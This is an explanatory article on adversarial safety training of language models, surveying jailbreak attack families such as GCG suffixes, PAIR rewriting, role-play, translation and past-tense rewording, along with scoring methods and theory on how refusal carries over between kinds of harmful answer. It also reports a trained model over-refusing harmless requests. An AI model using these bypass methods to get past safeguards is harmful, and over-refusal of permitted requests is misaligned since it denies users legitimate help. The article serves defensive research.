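# Behavioural narrowness in the adversarial training of language models

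## How simulated attacks are used in safety training

Adversarial training is a method of making language models harder to misuse. Developers attack their model during training and teach it to refuse harmful requests even under attack. Critics of current practice say these simulated attacks draw out too few kinds of harmful answer. Chen, Wang and colleagues call this weakness behavioural narrowness in *Target-Free Latent Safety Alignment* (2026). Critics object to how developers build the attacks, especially to most methods' use of a harmful answer chosen in advance.

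### Refusals and jailbreaks

A language model trained on internet text can answer almost any request, including harmful ones. Developers therefore add safety training, which teaches the model to refuse harmful requests while still answering harmless ones. This often produces a model that identifies a request as harmful and declines to carry it out, which Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024) describe as a refusal mechanism in *HarmBench*, a standard test suite for attacks and defences.

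A jailbreak is an input that gets a safety-trained model to give an answer it would normally refuse. Suppose a bookshop trains its assistant never to reveal how a detective novel ends. The assistant refuses a customer who asks outright for the murderer's name. Another customer asks for the closing scene of a school play based on the book, and the assistant writes it, naming the murderer. This request is the attack prompt, and the scene is the attack output. The assistant could also have revealed the name in a flat statement, in a crossword clue or in French. Varied prompts do not guarantee varied outputs, since ten differently worded requests might all produce the same flat statement.

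In *Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators* (2026), Assogba, Cortellazzi and colleagues sort attack prompts into wrappers, which embed the original request in a template, and re-writers, which paraphrase it. Ordinary safety training stops neither kind reliably. Mazeika and colleagues ran 18 attack methods against 33 models and defences and found that every model did badly against at least one attack. More recently, *Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses* (2026) found that a model's size does not predict how well it resists attacks.

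### The two-level problem

Adversarial training came to language models from image recognition, where a change to a picture too small for a person to notice can make a classifier mislabel it. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, gave the method its usual mathematical form:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim \mathcal{D}}\Big[\max_{\delta\in \mathcal{S}} L(\theta,\, x+\delta,\, y)\Big]$$

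In the formula, x is an input and y is the correct response to it, both drawn from the training data D. The loss L is a number that grows as the model's response gets worse, and θ stands for the model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. The perturbation δ is the change the attacker makes, chosen from a set S of allowed changes. The inner step keeps the model fixed and searches S for the perturbation that raises the loss most. The outer step then keeps that perturbation fixed and adjusts θ to lower the average loss. The two steps alternate because updating the model changes its weak points.

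For a language model, x is a harmful request and y is a refusal, so the outer step teaches the model to refuse while the perturbation is in place. A model could meet that goal by refusing everything, so developers add a second term on harmless requests. Mazeika and colleagues mix in ordinary conversations, while Chen and colleagues penalise the model for drifting from its original answers.

If the loss in the formula is small for every perturbation in S, no attack in S succeeds. This guarantee does not cover attacks outside S, and in practice the inner step only approximates the true maximum. Mądry and colleagues restarted their search from many random points and found that it kept reaching about the same loss, which they took as a sign that the search was reliable. But the perturbations it found were far apart. So even for images, a search that returns one strong attack misses many others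 that are about as strong.

### Where the attack acts

A simulated attack on a language model can change the text of a request, its embeddings or the model's internal activations. The model splits the text into tokens and looks up an embedding for each, a long list of numbers that represents the token. A stack of layers then transforms these lists step by step, and the intermediate results are the activations. The last layer produces a probability for every possible next token.

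Attacks that change the text of a prompt come closest to what a real user can do. Early attempts to train against them achieved little. R2D2 (Robust Refusal Dynamic Defense), which Mazeika and colleagues introduced with HarmBench, was the first method to succeed against a range of attacks. It appends a string of tokens to each harmful request and uses an automatic search called GCG to choose the string. One such search took 20 minutes on a model with 7 billion parameters, far too long to repeat at every training step. R2D2 therefore keeps a pool of 180 attacks and improves them during training. Each training step draws eight attacks, refines them with five search steps and trains the model on the result. The full run still took 16 hours on eight data-centre graphics processors.

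The search is slow because tokens are discrete. A vocabulary of 32,000 tokens allows about 10^90 different strings of length 20, and there is no halfway point between one token and the next. The model's gradient shows how tiny changes to the numbers representing the tokens would affect the loss, so the search can use it only to find promising swaps. It must then run the model on each candidate to see whether the swap helps.

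Embeddings and activations are continuous, so an attack on them can follow the gradient directly. Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks*, let the attack move each token's embedding a short distance in any direction. Each attack took ten forward and ten backward passes through the model, compared with 2,565 forward and five backward passes for R2D2. One training update took 3.2 seconds instead of 1,567.8, and the whole training run used at least 299 times less compute.

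Latent adversarial training (LAT) attacks activations deeper in the model and leaves the prompt unchanged. *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs* (Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues, 2024) tests several versions. The main one for jailbreaks adds perturbations at four layers at once, each with a cap on its size, and only at the positions that hold the prompt. Because inner layers represent content more abstractly, the team hypothesised that training there might reach the mechanisms behind a harmful behaviour. On Llama-3-8B, an open model from Meta, the success rate of GCG fell from 19.7% to 0.9% after training that combined embedding and latent attacks. On the older Llama-2-7B, the same method used over 700 times fewer passes than R2D2 and about 36 times fewer hours of processor time. Some later methods remove a "refusal direction" from the activations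 instead of searching for a perturbation.

A perturbation like this may not match any prompt a person could type, so training against it is useful only if the resistance carries over to text. Xhonneux and colleagues found that it does, at least for the attacks they tried. Across variants of Gemma, a small Google model, the loss under embedding attacks and the loss under GCG, a text attack, had a correlation of 0.99. However, both attacks push the model towards a harmful answer chosen beforehand, so the correlation is good evidence that embedding attacks can stand in for text attacks, but much weaker evidence about attacks that lead to other sorts of answer.

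### The target completion

In the original formula, the attacker only tries to make the correct response less likely. Applied to a language model, this objective makes a refusal less likely but doesn't specify what should replace it, so even gibberish would satisfy it. Sheshadri and colleagues compared training on these untargeted attacks with training on targeted ones, and found that the untargeted version worked about as well against some jailbreaks and much worse against others. Most methods therefore aim the attack at a target completion, which is a harmful answer, or its opening words, that the developers write or generate beforehand.

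The practice goes back to GCG, which Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*. Their target is an affirmative opening that restates the request. For the bookshop, it might be "Sure, here is who committed the murder". A model that begins this way usually goes on to produce the forbidden content. Zou and colleagues decided against using a complete answer as the target, partly because it would fit only one request. They also pointed out that a request usually has many suitable answers, some of which the model may be more likely to give than the prewritten one.

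Sheshadri and colleagues did use prewritten answers. Their training data consist of triples: a harmful request, a harmful answer written by a compliant model (Zephyr-7B) and a refusal written by Llama-2. The inner step then solves, in a slightly simplified version of the notation of Chen and colleagues,

$$\delta^{*} = \arg\max_{\delta}\; \log p_\theta\big(y_{\text{harm}} \mid x,\; h+\delta\big)$$

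where h stands for the activations at the chosen layer, y_harm is the target completion, and a limit on the size of δ applies. In words, the search looks for the nudge to the activations that makes this one answer as probable as possible. The probability of an answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the ones before it, and the logarithm turns that product into a sum. The outer step then raises the probability of the refusal under the same nudge. In R2D2 and in the method of Xhonneux and colleagues it also lowers the probability of the target completion, so the prewritten answer shapes both halves of the training.

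A fixed target is convenient because the model can score a known answer in a single pass, without generating text, and every token of that answer contributes to the gradient. Nobody has to judge whether an output was harmful, because the developers decided that when they assembled the data. Letting the perturbed model write freely and then grading the result would take longer, and it would interrupt the gradient, since picking a token is a discrete choice. The drawback of a fixed target is that the score rises only when the chosen answer becomes more likely. If the target for the bookshop assistant is the flat statement, making the assistant write the play does not in itself raise the score.

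### The attacks that researchers test with

After training, researchers test the model with attacks in the prompt text, which is the part an outside user controls. The attack families below recur in the published results. The descriptions of the first four and of role-play templates follow HarmBench. *Best-of-N Jailbreaking* (2024) introduced the Best-of-N attack, and the description here follows a later analysis, *Depth, Not Breadth* (2026).

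| Attack family | How the attacker arrives at the prompt |
|---|---|
| GCG (greedy coordinate gradient) | A program searches for a string of tokens that, placed after the request, makes an affirmative opening more likely. |
| PAIR | A second language model rewrites the request over several rounds, guided by the replies it gets. |
| TAP | A second language model does the same but follows several lines of rewriting at once, as a branching tree. |
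| AutoDAN | A genetic algorithm mutates and recombines jailbreak prompts that people wrote. |
| Best-of-N | A program tries many random variations of the request, for instance in its characters, and keeps the first that works. |
| Role-play templates | People write a persona or fictional frame once and insert any request into it. |
| Translation | The attacker puts the request into another language, often one that is rare in training data. |
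| Code disguise | The attacker presents the request as a programming task. |

R2D2 uses GCG as its training attack, and almost all evaluations use GCG as a test, so a good result partly reflects resistance to an attack already seen in training. Simpler attacks can also be harder to resist than elaborate searches. Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues (2026), in *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs*, note that adversarially trained models still comply with harmful requests when someone just rewords them in the past tense or translates them.

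### How researchers score the outcome

The attack success rate (ASR) is either the share of attempts that obtain a harmful answer or the share of harmful requests for which at least one attempt does. The two can differ widely. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) show in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* that if each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, at least one of K attempts succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − p)^K. An attack that works once in a hundred tries therefore obtains harmful answers to about 60% of requests if the attacker can try each one 90 times.

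The success rate also depends on who or what judges whether an answer is harmful. Nguyen and colleagues put 50 requests to three models in languages with little training data. The attack's success rate was 96.0% when measured by a check for stock refusal phrases, but 2.7% when measured by a language model with stricter grading instructions. Many of the supposed successes did not answer the request. On one model, 31 of the 50 answers they reviewed only translated the request back into English.

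The stricter instructions came from StrongREJECT, which Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024) developed in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* to measure how much an answer would help an attacker. A grading model first classifies the answer as a refusal or a non-refusal, and refusals score zero. It rates other answers from 1 to 5 for how specific and how convincing they are, and the method rescales each rating to run from 0 to 1 and averages the two. For example, ratings of 4 and 3 give (4 + 3 − 2)/8, or 0.625. Lower scores mean the model resisted the attack better, and some papers multiply the scores by 100.

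Souly and colleagues checked the StrongREJECT grader against 1,361 answers rated by human labellers. Its ranking of jailbreak methods had a correlation of about 0.85 with the human ranking, while a ranking based on searching for refusal phrases had a correlation of −0.39. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (2026) compared six graders and also found StrongREJECT consistently close to human judgement, though a newer grader, JADES, did better.

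A model that refuses everything would score perfectly on both measures, so careful studies also report an over-refusal rate, which is the share of harmless requests that the model refuses. These requests are usually chosen because they resemble harmful ones. Xhonneux and colleagues found that the model trained with R2D2 refused "Tell me a story" but answered the same request when it began with "Could you please". The polite form also got it to answer a harmful request that it refused as a command. Most of the harmful requests in its training data were commands, and the model had learned to react to that grammatical form.

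## The argument about blind spots and the theory behind it

Chen and colleagues suspect that what happened to the R2D2 model with commands also happens with kinds of answer. If every simulated attack steers a model towards the same kind of harmful answer, the model may learn to refuse when steered that way but remain vulnerable to attacks that steer it towards other kinds.

### Three premises and a conclusion

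Their argument has three premises and a conclusion, and different evidence bears on each.

1. Real jailbreaks draw out many kinds of harmful answer. To test this, researchers have to collect successful jailbreaks and sort the answers.
2. The attacks that developers simulate in training draw out only a few kinds. Researchers can check this by letting the attacked model write freely and measuring how varied its answers are.
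3. Refusal learned on those few kinds does not carry over fully to the rest. The most direct test trains copies of one model on narrower and wider sets of harmful answers and keeps everything else equal. Tests against unfamiliar attackers and studies of the model's internals give indirect evidence.
4. So the trained model has blind spots, which are kinds of harmful answer that a jailbreak can still obtain. Attacks on finished models, including models in public use, would expose them.

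The conclusion depends on all three premises. If nearly all real jailbreaks ended in plain compliance, training on plain compliance would cover nearly all of them. Narrow training would also be enough if refusal carried over fully to other behaviours, however varied real jailbreaks were.

Chen and colleagues list direct compliance, role-play, hypothetical scenarios, code and multilingual bypasses as examples of real variety. Most of the works they cite for this list introduce attacks, such as PAIR, TAP and AutoDAN, so they document how people prompt models. A role-play prompt may get an answer in character, but it may also get ordinary instructions with a line of dialogue added. The list is therefore good evidence that attack strategies vary, but only suggestive evidence that models' answers do.

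Chen and colleagues begin their case that training attacks are narrow with how developers build them. Most of the attacks aim at a target completion. Methods based on the refusal direction have no target, and instead subtract the average activations for harmful requests from the average for harmless ones and push the model along the difference. Chen and colleagues argue that this only switches refusal off, so the model tends to comply directly. In both designs, each training step applies a single perturbation to a given request, which they think can bring out only one kind of answer.

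This last point is weaker than it looks. A training run has many steps, so it can include many kinds of answer even if each step involves only one. In the LAT method of Sheshadri and colleagues, each request also has its own target and its own perturbation. The only way to know whether the answers in a run resemble one another is to measure their similarity.

The carry-over premise is based on experiments. Chen and colleagues' mathematics concerns how to generate varied attacks, not whether refusal learned under one attack holds under another. They also accept that their method does not achieve full coverage. It adds vectors to the activations, so it explores only straight-line directions around the model's normal state, while they expect real jailbreak behaviour to have a more complicated shape. By their own argument, some blind spots should remain after their training too.

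### Four things called diversity

Papers on adversarial training use "diversity" for at least four things. The bookshop assistant can illustrate them.

| What varies | Examples |
|---|---|
| Topic of the harmful request | Who committed the murder; whether the detective survives; where the missing will was |
| Attack prompt | Ten rewordings of "Who did it?" |
| Attack strategy | A role-play frame; a translation; a string of tokens found by automatic search |
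| Kind of harmful answer | A flat statement; a scene from a play; a crossword clue; a reply in French |

Suppose the developers write a thousand attack prompts that ask about all three secrets and use all three strategies. They then give every prompt a target that begins "Sure, here is" and states the secret outright. The topics, prompts and strategies vary, but the kind of answer does not. Conversely, the developers could take one blunt question and perturb the activations in several ways, so that the assistant blurts out the name, writes the scene or replies in French. Chen and colleagues attempt something like this.

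The thousand-prompt case closely resembles a real one. For each harmful behaviour in their training data, Hu and colleagues generated 1,000 candidate prompts and kept the best 16, which gave 1,600 prompts in total. The prompts for one behaviour differ a good deal, but all are meant to elicit the same affirmative answer. Chen and colleagues object to the method for this reason.

Attack strategies and the answers they elicit also tend to vary together. An attacker who presents a request as a programming task will often get code back, so adding that strategy to the training data may also widen the range of answers without anyone recording it. If robustness improves when an experiment varies the prompts, the cause could be the prompts or the answers that came with them.

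To be testable, the argument needs kinds of answer that researchers define independently of refusal, for instance by an answer's form or meaning. If two answers counted as the same kind whenever learning to refuse one brought refusal of the other, refusal could never carry over from one kind to another, and the carry-over premise would be true by definition. Kinds must also be broader than individual wordings. If every new wording were a new kind, all training sets would be hopelessly narrow and the complaint about narrowness would be empty.

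### A toy calculation

The figures in this example are invented. Suppose a model gives in to 60% of jailbreak attempts, whatever kind of answer they draw out. Its developers run adversarial training on one kind of answer, which accounts for 40% of real jailbreaks, and failures on that kind fall to 2%. The overall failure rate then depends on f, the failure rate on all the other kinds:

$$\text{total failure} = 0.4 \times 0.02 + 0.6 \times f$$

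If the training had no effect on the other kinds, f is still 0.6 and the total failure rate is 36.8%. If refusal carried over well enough to lower f to 0.1, the total failure rate is 6.8%. A test limited to the covered kind would show 2% in both cases.

What the developers should do next also depends on this difference. Eliminating failures on the covered kind would lower the total failure rate by only 0.8 percentage points, with or without carry-over. If the training were extended to kinds that make up 70% of real jailbreaks, and the model still failed on 2% of the jailbreaks covered, the total would fall from 36.8% to 19.4% without carry-over, but only from 6.8% to 4.4% with it. Critics who call for more behavioural coverage are therefore assuming that carry-over is poor.

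Once real attackers noticed the gap, they would abandon the 40–60 split and try only the uncovered kinds, and the failure rate would rise to 60% in the first case and 10% in the second. Even 10% may be too high, since ten independent attempts at that rate succeed at least once about 65% of the time.

Carry-over can also be negative. *Incomplete Prompt Jailbreaks in Large Language Models* (2026) studies prompts that break off unfinished, inviting the model to continue harmful text. Safety tuning on three types of incomplete prompt made the model more vulnerable to most of the untrained types, with one exception. The paper attributes this to the model having learned to recognise surface patterns. Abrupt refusals may also be a cause, because they clash with the model's tendency to continue a text coherently. These are also categories of prompts rather than answers, and the training was ordinary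 fine-tuning without a simulated attack, so the result shows that carry-over can fail but not how it behaves across kinds of answer.

### Population risk and training risk

Hu and colleagues state the worry about coverage mathematically, although their version is about prompts. They start from the two-level problem of Mądry and colleagues, but y now stands for the harmful answer that a prompt x draws out instead of the refusal. The robust loss ℓ_rob(x, y; θ) is the model's loss on that pair under the worst allowed perturbation. The population robust risk is the average of this loss over q, the true distribution of prompts and answers in natural language, and the empirical robust risk is its average over the training set D.

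$$R_{\text{pop}}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim q}\big[\ell_{\text{rob}}(x,y;\theta)\big], \qquad R_{\text{emp}}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\big[\ell_{\text{rob}}(x,y;\theta)\big]$$

Developers want the population risk to be low but can only work on the empirical one. They also never compute the empirical risk exactly, because the search for the worst perturbation may stop short of it. If R̂_emp is the risk under the perturbations that the search actually found, the total shortfall splits into two parts:

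$$R_{\text{pop}} - \hat{R}_{\text{emp}} = \underbrace{(R_{\text{pop}} - R_{\text{emp}})}_{\text{data coverage}} + \underbrace{(R_{\text{emp}} - \hat{R}_{\text{emp}})}_{\text{attack optimisation}}$$

The attack-optimisation error is never negative, since no search can find a loss above the maximum. Hu and colleagues argue that earlier methods focused on reducing this error and neglected data coverage. Their example is past-tense rewording. A request in the past tense is an ordinary sentence, not tuned against a particular model, and it works as an attack because the training set contained nothing like it. A more thorough search around each training prompt might not find it.

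To improve coverage, the proposed method starts from a harmful answer and looks for prompts that would lead to it. In the bookshop example, this means starting from the sentence that names the murderer and generating questions it would naturally answer. This is hard for most language models because they are built to predict an answer from a prompt. A diffusion language model learns prompts and answers jointly, so it can hold the answer fixed and fill in the prompt. R_diff is the robust risk when the prompts come from such a model.

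### The surrogate bound

Hu and colleagues prove that R_diff is close to the population risk if the diffusion model imitates real prompts well. Let q̃ be the part of q in which the answer is harmful, and let p_diff(x | y) be the probability that the diffusion model writes prompt x when given answer y. The theorem has two assumptions:

$$|\ell_{\text{rob}}(x,y;\theta)| \le M \qquad \text{and} \qquad \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\tilde q}\big[\mathrm{TV}\big(q(\cdot\mid y),\, p_{\text{diff}}(\cdot\mid y)\big)\big] \le \varepsilon$$

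TV is the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same set of prompts. It is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they have no overlap. Under these assumptions,

$$|R_{\text{pop}}(\theta) - R_{\text{diff}}(\theta)| \le 2M\varepsilon$$

The proof is short. Both risks begin by drawing a harmful answer y from q̃ and differ only in where the prompt comes from. For a fixed y, the difference between them is

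$$\Big|\sum_x \ell_{\text{rob}}(x,y;\theta)\,\big(q(x\mid y) - p_{\text{diff}}(x\mid y)\big)\Big| \;\le\; M\sum_x \big|q(x\mid y) - p_{\text{diff}}(x\mid y)\big| \;=\; 2M\cdot \mathrm{TV}$$

The inequality holds because the loss never exceeds M in size, and the final equality holds because the sum of absolute differences is twice the total variation distance. Averaging over y turns TV into at most ε. (The paper's main text defines the population risk over all of q, but the proof uses only the harmful part, and the bound applies to that version.)

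The assumption that the loss is bounded is fairly mild, but it does not hold automatically. The training loss contains the logarithm of the refusal's probability, so it grows without limit as that probability approaches zero. Hu and colleagues note that developers can enforce a bound by clipping the loss at M. Clipping treats all failures with a loss above M as equally bad. In their own training runs, they removed the loss thresholds used in the method they had built on, because robustness improved without them.

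A bigger difficulty is that Hu and colleagues assume ε is small and do not measure it. Measuring it would require the true distribution of prompts behind each harmful answer, which nobody has. Yet the bound's usefulness depends entirely on ε, because two averages of a loss between −M and M can never differ by more than 2M, whatever ε is. Suppose that real attackers write 30% of their prompts in styles that the diffusion model never produces. Then ε is at least 0.3, and the bound is no tighter than 0.6M.

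The theorem also concerns everything the diffusion model might write, whereas the developers train on a filtered selection of 1,600 prompts. Using a finite sample brings back some of the data-coverage error that the method was meant to remove, and the filter shifts the distribution towards prompts that work well against the current model. That shift may be useful, but the bound does not account for it.

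### Missing answers

For the argument about blind spots, what matters most is where the harmful answers come from. Both risks in the theorem draw them from the true distribution q̃, so any mismatch in answers drops out before the proof begins. In practice Hu and colleagues take the answers from a fixed dataset. If r is the distribution of answers in that dataset, and R_train is the risk with answers from r and prompts from the diffusion model, a second application of the same inequality gives the missing term:

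$$|R_{\text{pop}} - R_{\text{train}}| \le 2M\varepsilon + 2M\cdot \mathrm{TV}(\tilde q_Y,\, r)$$

Here q̃_Y is the true distribution of harmful answers. In the toy case, the dataset contains only the kind of answer that makes up 40% of real jailbreaks, so the distance between q̃_Y and r is at least 0.6. The second term is then at least 1.2M, so the bound allows a gap more than half as large as the largest possible one. Better prompts would shrink only the first term.

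The gap can be small even when the bound is loose, because the inequality allows for the worst loss consistent with the limit M, including one that is low on every covered answer and high on every other. A model whose refusal carries over well also has a low loss on the missing answers. The two toy models have the same training answers, and therefore the same distance between q̃_Y and r, but their total failure is 36.8% and 6.8%. Distances between datasets can show where a blind spot might be, but researchers have to examine the model to find out whether one exists.

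### Bounds for unfamiliar attacks

*Ensemble Adversarial Training* (2017), a paper on image classifiers, addresses the mismatch between training attacks and later ones more directly. It trains a classifier on altered images computed against several other models. It also adapts earlier theory on learning across domains to limit how far the error on a future attacker can differ from the error in training. The limit is the sum of a discrepancy between the training and future attackers and terms that shrink as the training set grows. The discrepancy is small if the models that are robust to the training attacks are also the ones that are robust to the future attacks. More data cannot remove this discrepancy, so the guarantee is useful only for future attackers "not too different" from the ones in training.

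The experiments in the same paper give little evidence that variety helps by itself. Going from three sources of attack images to four reduced the worst error on attacks transferred from unfamiliar models by only 0.6 percentage points, from 34.0% to 33.4%. The error on a simple attack computed against the classifier itself rose from 30.0% to 43.3%, because that attack now made up a smaller share of the training data. Most of the benefit came from using attacks that did not depend on the model in training. When the amount of training is fixed, adding a new attack leaves less training for the others, and the same could happen if developers of language models spread their training over more kinds of answer.

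Dai, Mahloujifar and Mittal (2022), in *Formulating Robustness Against Unforeseen Attacks*, separate the two sources of error explicitly. They write S for the set of attacks in training, T for a larger set that the model meets later, L for the true risk and L̂ for the risk on the training sample:

$$L_T - \hat L_S = \underbrace{(L_T - L_S)}_{\text{threat-model gap}} + \underbrace{(L_S - \hat L_S)}_{\text{sample gap}}$$

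More training data of the same sort reduces the sample gap. The threat-model gap remains even with unlimited data, and it corresponds to the carry-over problem. To bound it, Dai and colleagues treat the model as a feature extractor h, which turns an input into a list of numbers, followed by a classifier that reads those numbers. They then ask how far an attacker can move the features:

$$L_T - L_S \;\le\; \rho\,\sigma\;\mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{x_1,x_2\in T(x)} \|h(x_1)-h(x_2)\|\Big]$$

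T(x) contains the altered versions of x that the later attacker can produce, and ρ and σ limit how quickly the loss and the classifier can change. If all of those versions have similar features, the classifier gives about the same result for each, and robustness carries over even to attacks absent from training.

Unlike the distance between datasets, this quantity depends on the model. It suggests that researchers could investigate carry-over in language models by comparing what different jailbreaks do to the activations. But developers cannot calculate it for an attack they have not imagined, so Dai and colleagues need a further assumption that links the movement under the training attacks to the movement under the later ones. Their setting is also simpler than that of language models, because an image has one correct label, while a language model can fail in many ways.

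### Short suffixes against long ones

One theoretical result favours narrow training. In *Short-length Adversarial Training Helps LLMs Defend Long-length Jailbreak Attacks*, Fu, Ding and colleagues (2025) study attacks that, like GCG, add a suffix to the request. Longer suffixes make stronger attacks but take more time and memory to find. They prove, for a simplified model, that training on suffixes with a length of order √M is enough to defend against suffixes with a length of order M.

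The simplified model is a transformer with a single linear attention layer, and its task is linear regression. Its prompt contains N solved examples, each with d input numbers, and it has to predict the answer for a new case. The attacker appends M further examples and may shift the inputs of each by a limited distance, so as to make the prediction as wrong as possible. If the model trains against M_train shifted examples and later faces M_test of them, its error is at most

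$$O(d) + O\!\left(\frac{d^2}{N}\right) + O\!\left(N^2\,\frac{M_{\text{test}}^2}{M_{\text{train}}^4}\right)$$

The last term is the product of two factors. The first is the damage that an attack can do, which grows with M_test²/N². The second is the square of the weight that the model gives to everything in its prompt. Training against more shifted examples reduces that weight, and its square shrinks in proportion to N⁴/M_train⁴. The product stays constant when √M_test/M_train does, so an attack suffix four times as long requires a training suffix only twice as long. The theorem keeps the bound from growing but does not make it small. When M_train equals √M_test, for example, the last term is still of order N². The result also assumes that neither suffix is much longer than the original prompt.

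Protection carries over between attack lengths here because attacks of every length act through the examples in the prompt, and training makes the model less sensitive to those examples in general. This setting has no counterpart to different kinds of harmful answer, because the model outputs a single number and the attacker only wants it to be wrong. Fu and colleagues point out this difference, noting that their attack is untargeted while a suffix jailbreak aims at specified harmful content. Lengths also lie on a scale, so it makes sense to ask how far along it the protection reaches. A flat statement and a scene from a play are not points on a scale of length, so no similar rate is available for the step from one to the other.

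To test the pattern in real language models, Fu and colleagues trained five models of 7 to 8 billion parameters against GCG with suffixes of 5 to 50 tokens, then attacked the models with suffixes of 5 to 120 tokens. An attack counted as successful if any of ten answers was harmful. For GCG, the success rate rose with √M_test/M_train in all five models, with correlations above 0.7. The effect is clearest in a separate test on the larger Vicuna-13B. The table gives GCG's success rate at four suffix lengths.

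| Training | 5 tokens | 20 tokens | 60 tokens | 120 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adversarial training | 92% | 99% | 98% | 98% |
| Suffixes of 5 tokens | 11% | 30% | 55% | 68% |
| Suffixes of 20 tokens | 12% | 11% | 6% | 7% |

Training on 20-token suffixes protected the model against suffixes six times as long. Training on 5-token suffixes worked almost as well against 5-token attacks but protected the model less and less as the attacks got longer. A developer who tested only with 5-token suffixes would have judged the two versions about equal. Narrow training can therefore be enough when attacks vary in length, but only if the training suffixes are above some minimum length. The theorem leaves its constants unspecified, so it can't be used to calculate that minimum.

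The pattern was less regular for suffix attacks that were not used in training. On Llama-3-8B, none of the four other suffix attacks had a success rate that correlated significantly with the ratio. For AmpleGCG and AutoDAN (not the genetic algorithm of the same name), Fu and colleagues attribute this to training having pushed success rates close to zero in most cases, which left little variation to correlate. For BEAST and GCQ, they suggest that training on a single attack may not generalise well to unseen ones. The results carried over better when they trained with BEAST and tested with GCG, whose success rate had a correlation with the ratio of 0.91 on Vicuna-7B and 0.88 on Qwen2.5-7B.

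Fu and colleagues also tried two attacks that use no suffix. DeepInception, a hand-written role-play prompt, succeeded on 76% of requests against the original Vicuna-7B and on none after training with 20-token suffixes. On Qwen2.5-7B, training with 5-token suffixes was enough to cut its success rate from 89% to zero. Training on meaningless strings thus gave strong protection against a fictional frame, which counts against the idea that training on one strategy protects against that strategy alone. The rewriting attack PAIR remained more effective. Its success rate on Vicuna-7B fell from 84% to 53% after training with 5-token suffixes and stayed between 42% and 55% with longer ones. Fu and colleagues infer that suffix attacks and other jailbreaks may work through different mechanisms. Their judge recorded only whether an answer was harmful, so PAIR's remaining successes could be due to unfamiliar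 kinds of answer or simply to unfamiliar prompts.

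## Measurements of how varied simulated attacks are

Researchers can check whether training attacks draw out only a few kinds of harmful answer by measuring how much the answers differ. Most have instead measured how much the attack prompts differ. Much of the evidence comes from automated red teaming, in which one language model, the attack generator, learns to write prompts that make another model misbehave. Developers can use the successful prompts to find weaknesses or as training data. Attack generators tend to repeat themselves, a failure known as mode collapse. Attacks with a target completion also tend to produce one kind of answer, but for a different reason, so fixing one problem does not fix the other.

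### Why attack generators repeat themselves

Developers usually train an attack generator by reinforcement learning. The generator writes a prompt x, the attacked model answers, and a judge model scores the answer for harmfulness. This score is the reward, r(x). If p(x) is the probability that the generator writes prompt x, training tries to raise the average reward:

$$\sum_x p(x)\, r(x)$$

The generator's average score cannot exceed the score of the best prompt, so it maximises the average by writing that prompt every time. Including a prompt that scores even slightly lower reduces the average. If two prompts tie for the highest score, the objective gives no extra reward for keeping both.

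Many developers therefore add a penalty for moving away from a reference model, which is often the generator as it was before reinforcement learning. Wang, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *Quality-Diversity Red-Teaming*, give the usual form, shown here in simplified notation:

$$\max_p\; \mathbb{E}_{x\sim p}[r(x)] - \lambda\, \mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, p_{\text{ref}})$$

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two distributions match and grows as they separate. The number λ sets the strength of the penalty. This problem has an exact solution:

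$$p^{*}(x) = \frac{p_{\text{ref}}(x)\, e^{r(x)/\lambda}}{Z}$$

Z is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Writing the objective in terms of p* gives λ log Z − λ KL(p‖p*). Only the second term depends on p, and it reaches its maximum of zero when p equals p*.

A GFlowNet (generative flow network) is instead trained to write each prompt with probability proportional to its reward. The table compares the ideal results for three attacks with rewards of 0.90, 0.88 and 0.85, assuming the reference model writes all three equally often.

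| Training objective | Reward 0.90 | Reward 0.88 | Reward 0.85 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest average reward | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| With penalty, λ = 0.01 | 88% | 12% | under 1% |
| With penalty, λ = 0.1 | 41% | 34% | 25% |
| In proportion to reward | 34% | 33% | 32% |

A penalty can therefore preserve most of the variety or very little, depending on λ. It preserves only the variety that the reference model already had, because a prompt with a reference probability of zero stays at zero. Proportional sampling can produce mostly weak attacks when there are many of them. If there were also 1,000 weak attacks with a reward of 0.05 each, the generator would make only about 5% of its attempts with the three strong ones.

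### Why a fixed target leads to one kind of answer

A search that uses a target completion scores prompts only by how likely they make that completion, so even very different prompts can lead to responses with the same opening.

Geisler, Wollschläger and colleagues (2025), in *REINFORCE Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models*, replace the fixed target with an objective that covers all the answers the attacked model might give. With x̃ for the attack prompt and R(y) for a judge's harmfulness score between 0 and 1, the two objectives are

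$$\max_{\tilde x}\; P(y_{\text{target}} \mid \tilde x) \qquad\text{and}\qquad \max_{\tilde x}\; \mathbb{E}_{y\sim P(\cdot\mid\tilde x)}\big[R(y)\big]$$

If the judge's score equals the probability that an answer is harmful, the expression on the right is the overall probability of a harmful answer of any kind.

This objective requires sampled answers, and sampling interrupts the gradient. REINFORCE, a standard algorithm in reinforcement learning, gets around the problem by sampling K answers and weighting the gradient of each by how its score compares with the others:

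$$\sum_{i=1}^{K}\Big[R(y_i) - \frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{j\neq i}R(y_j)\Big]\,\nabla \log P(y_i\mid\tilde x)$$

The search moves towards prompts that make more harmful answers more likely and less harmful answers less likely. Each step uses up to four answers: the usual affirmative opening, a randomly sampled answer, the answer the model gives when it always picks the most likely next token, and the most likely harmful answer it has produced so far in the attack. The older objective is a special case that uses only the affirmative opening.

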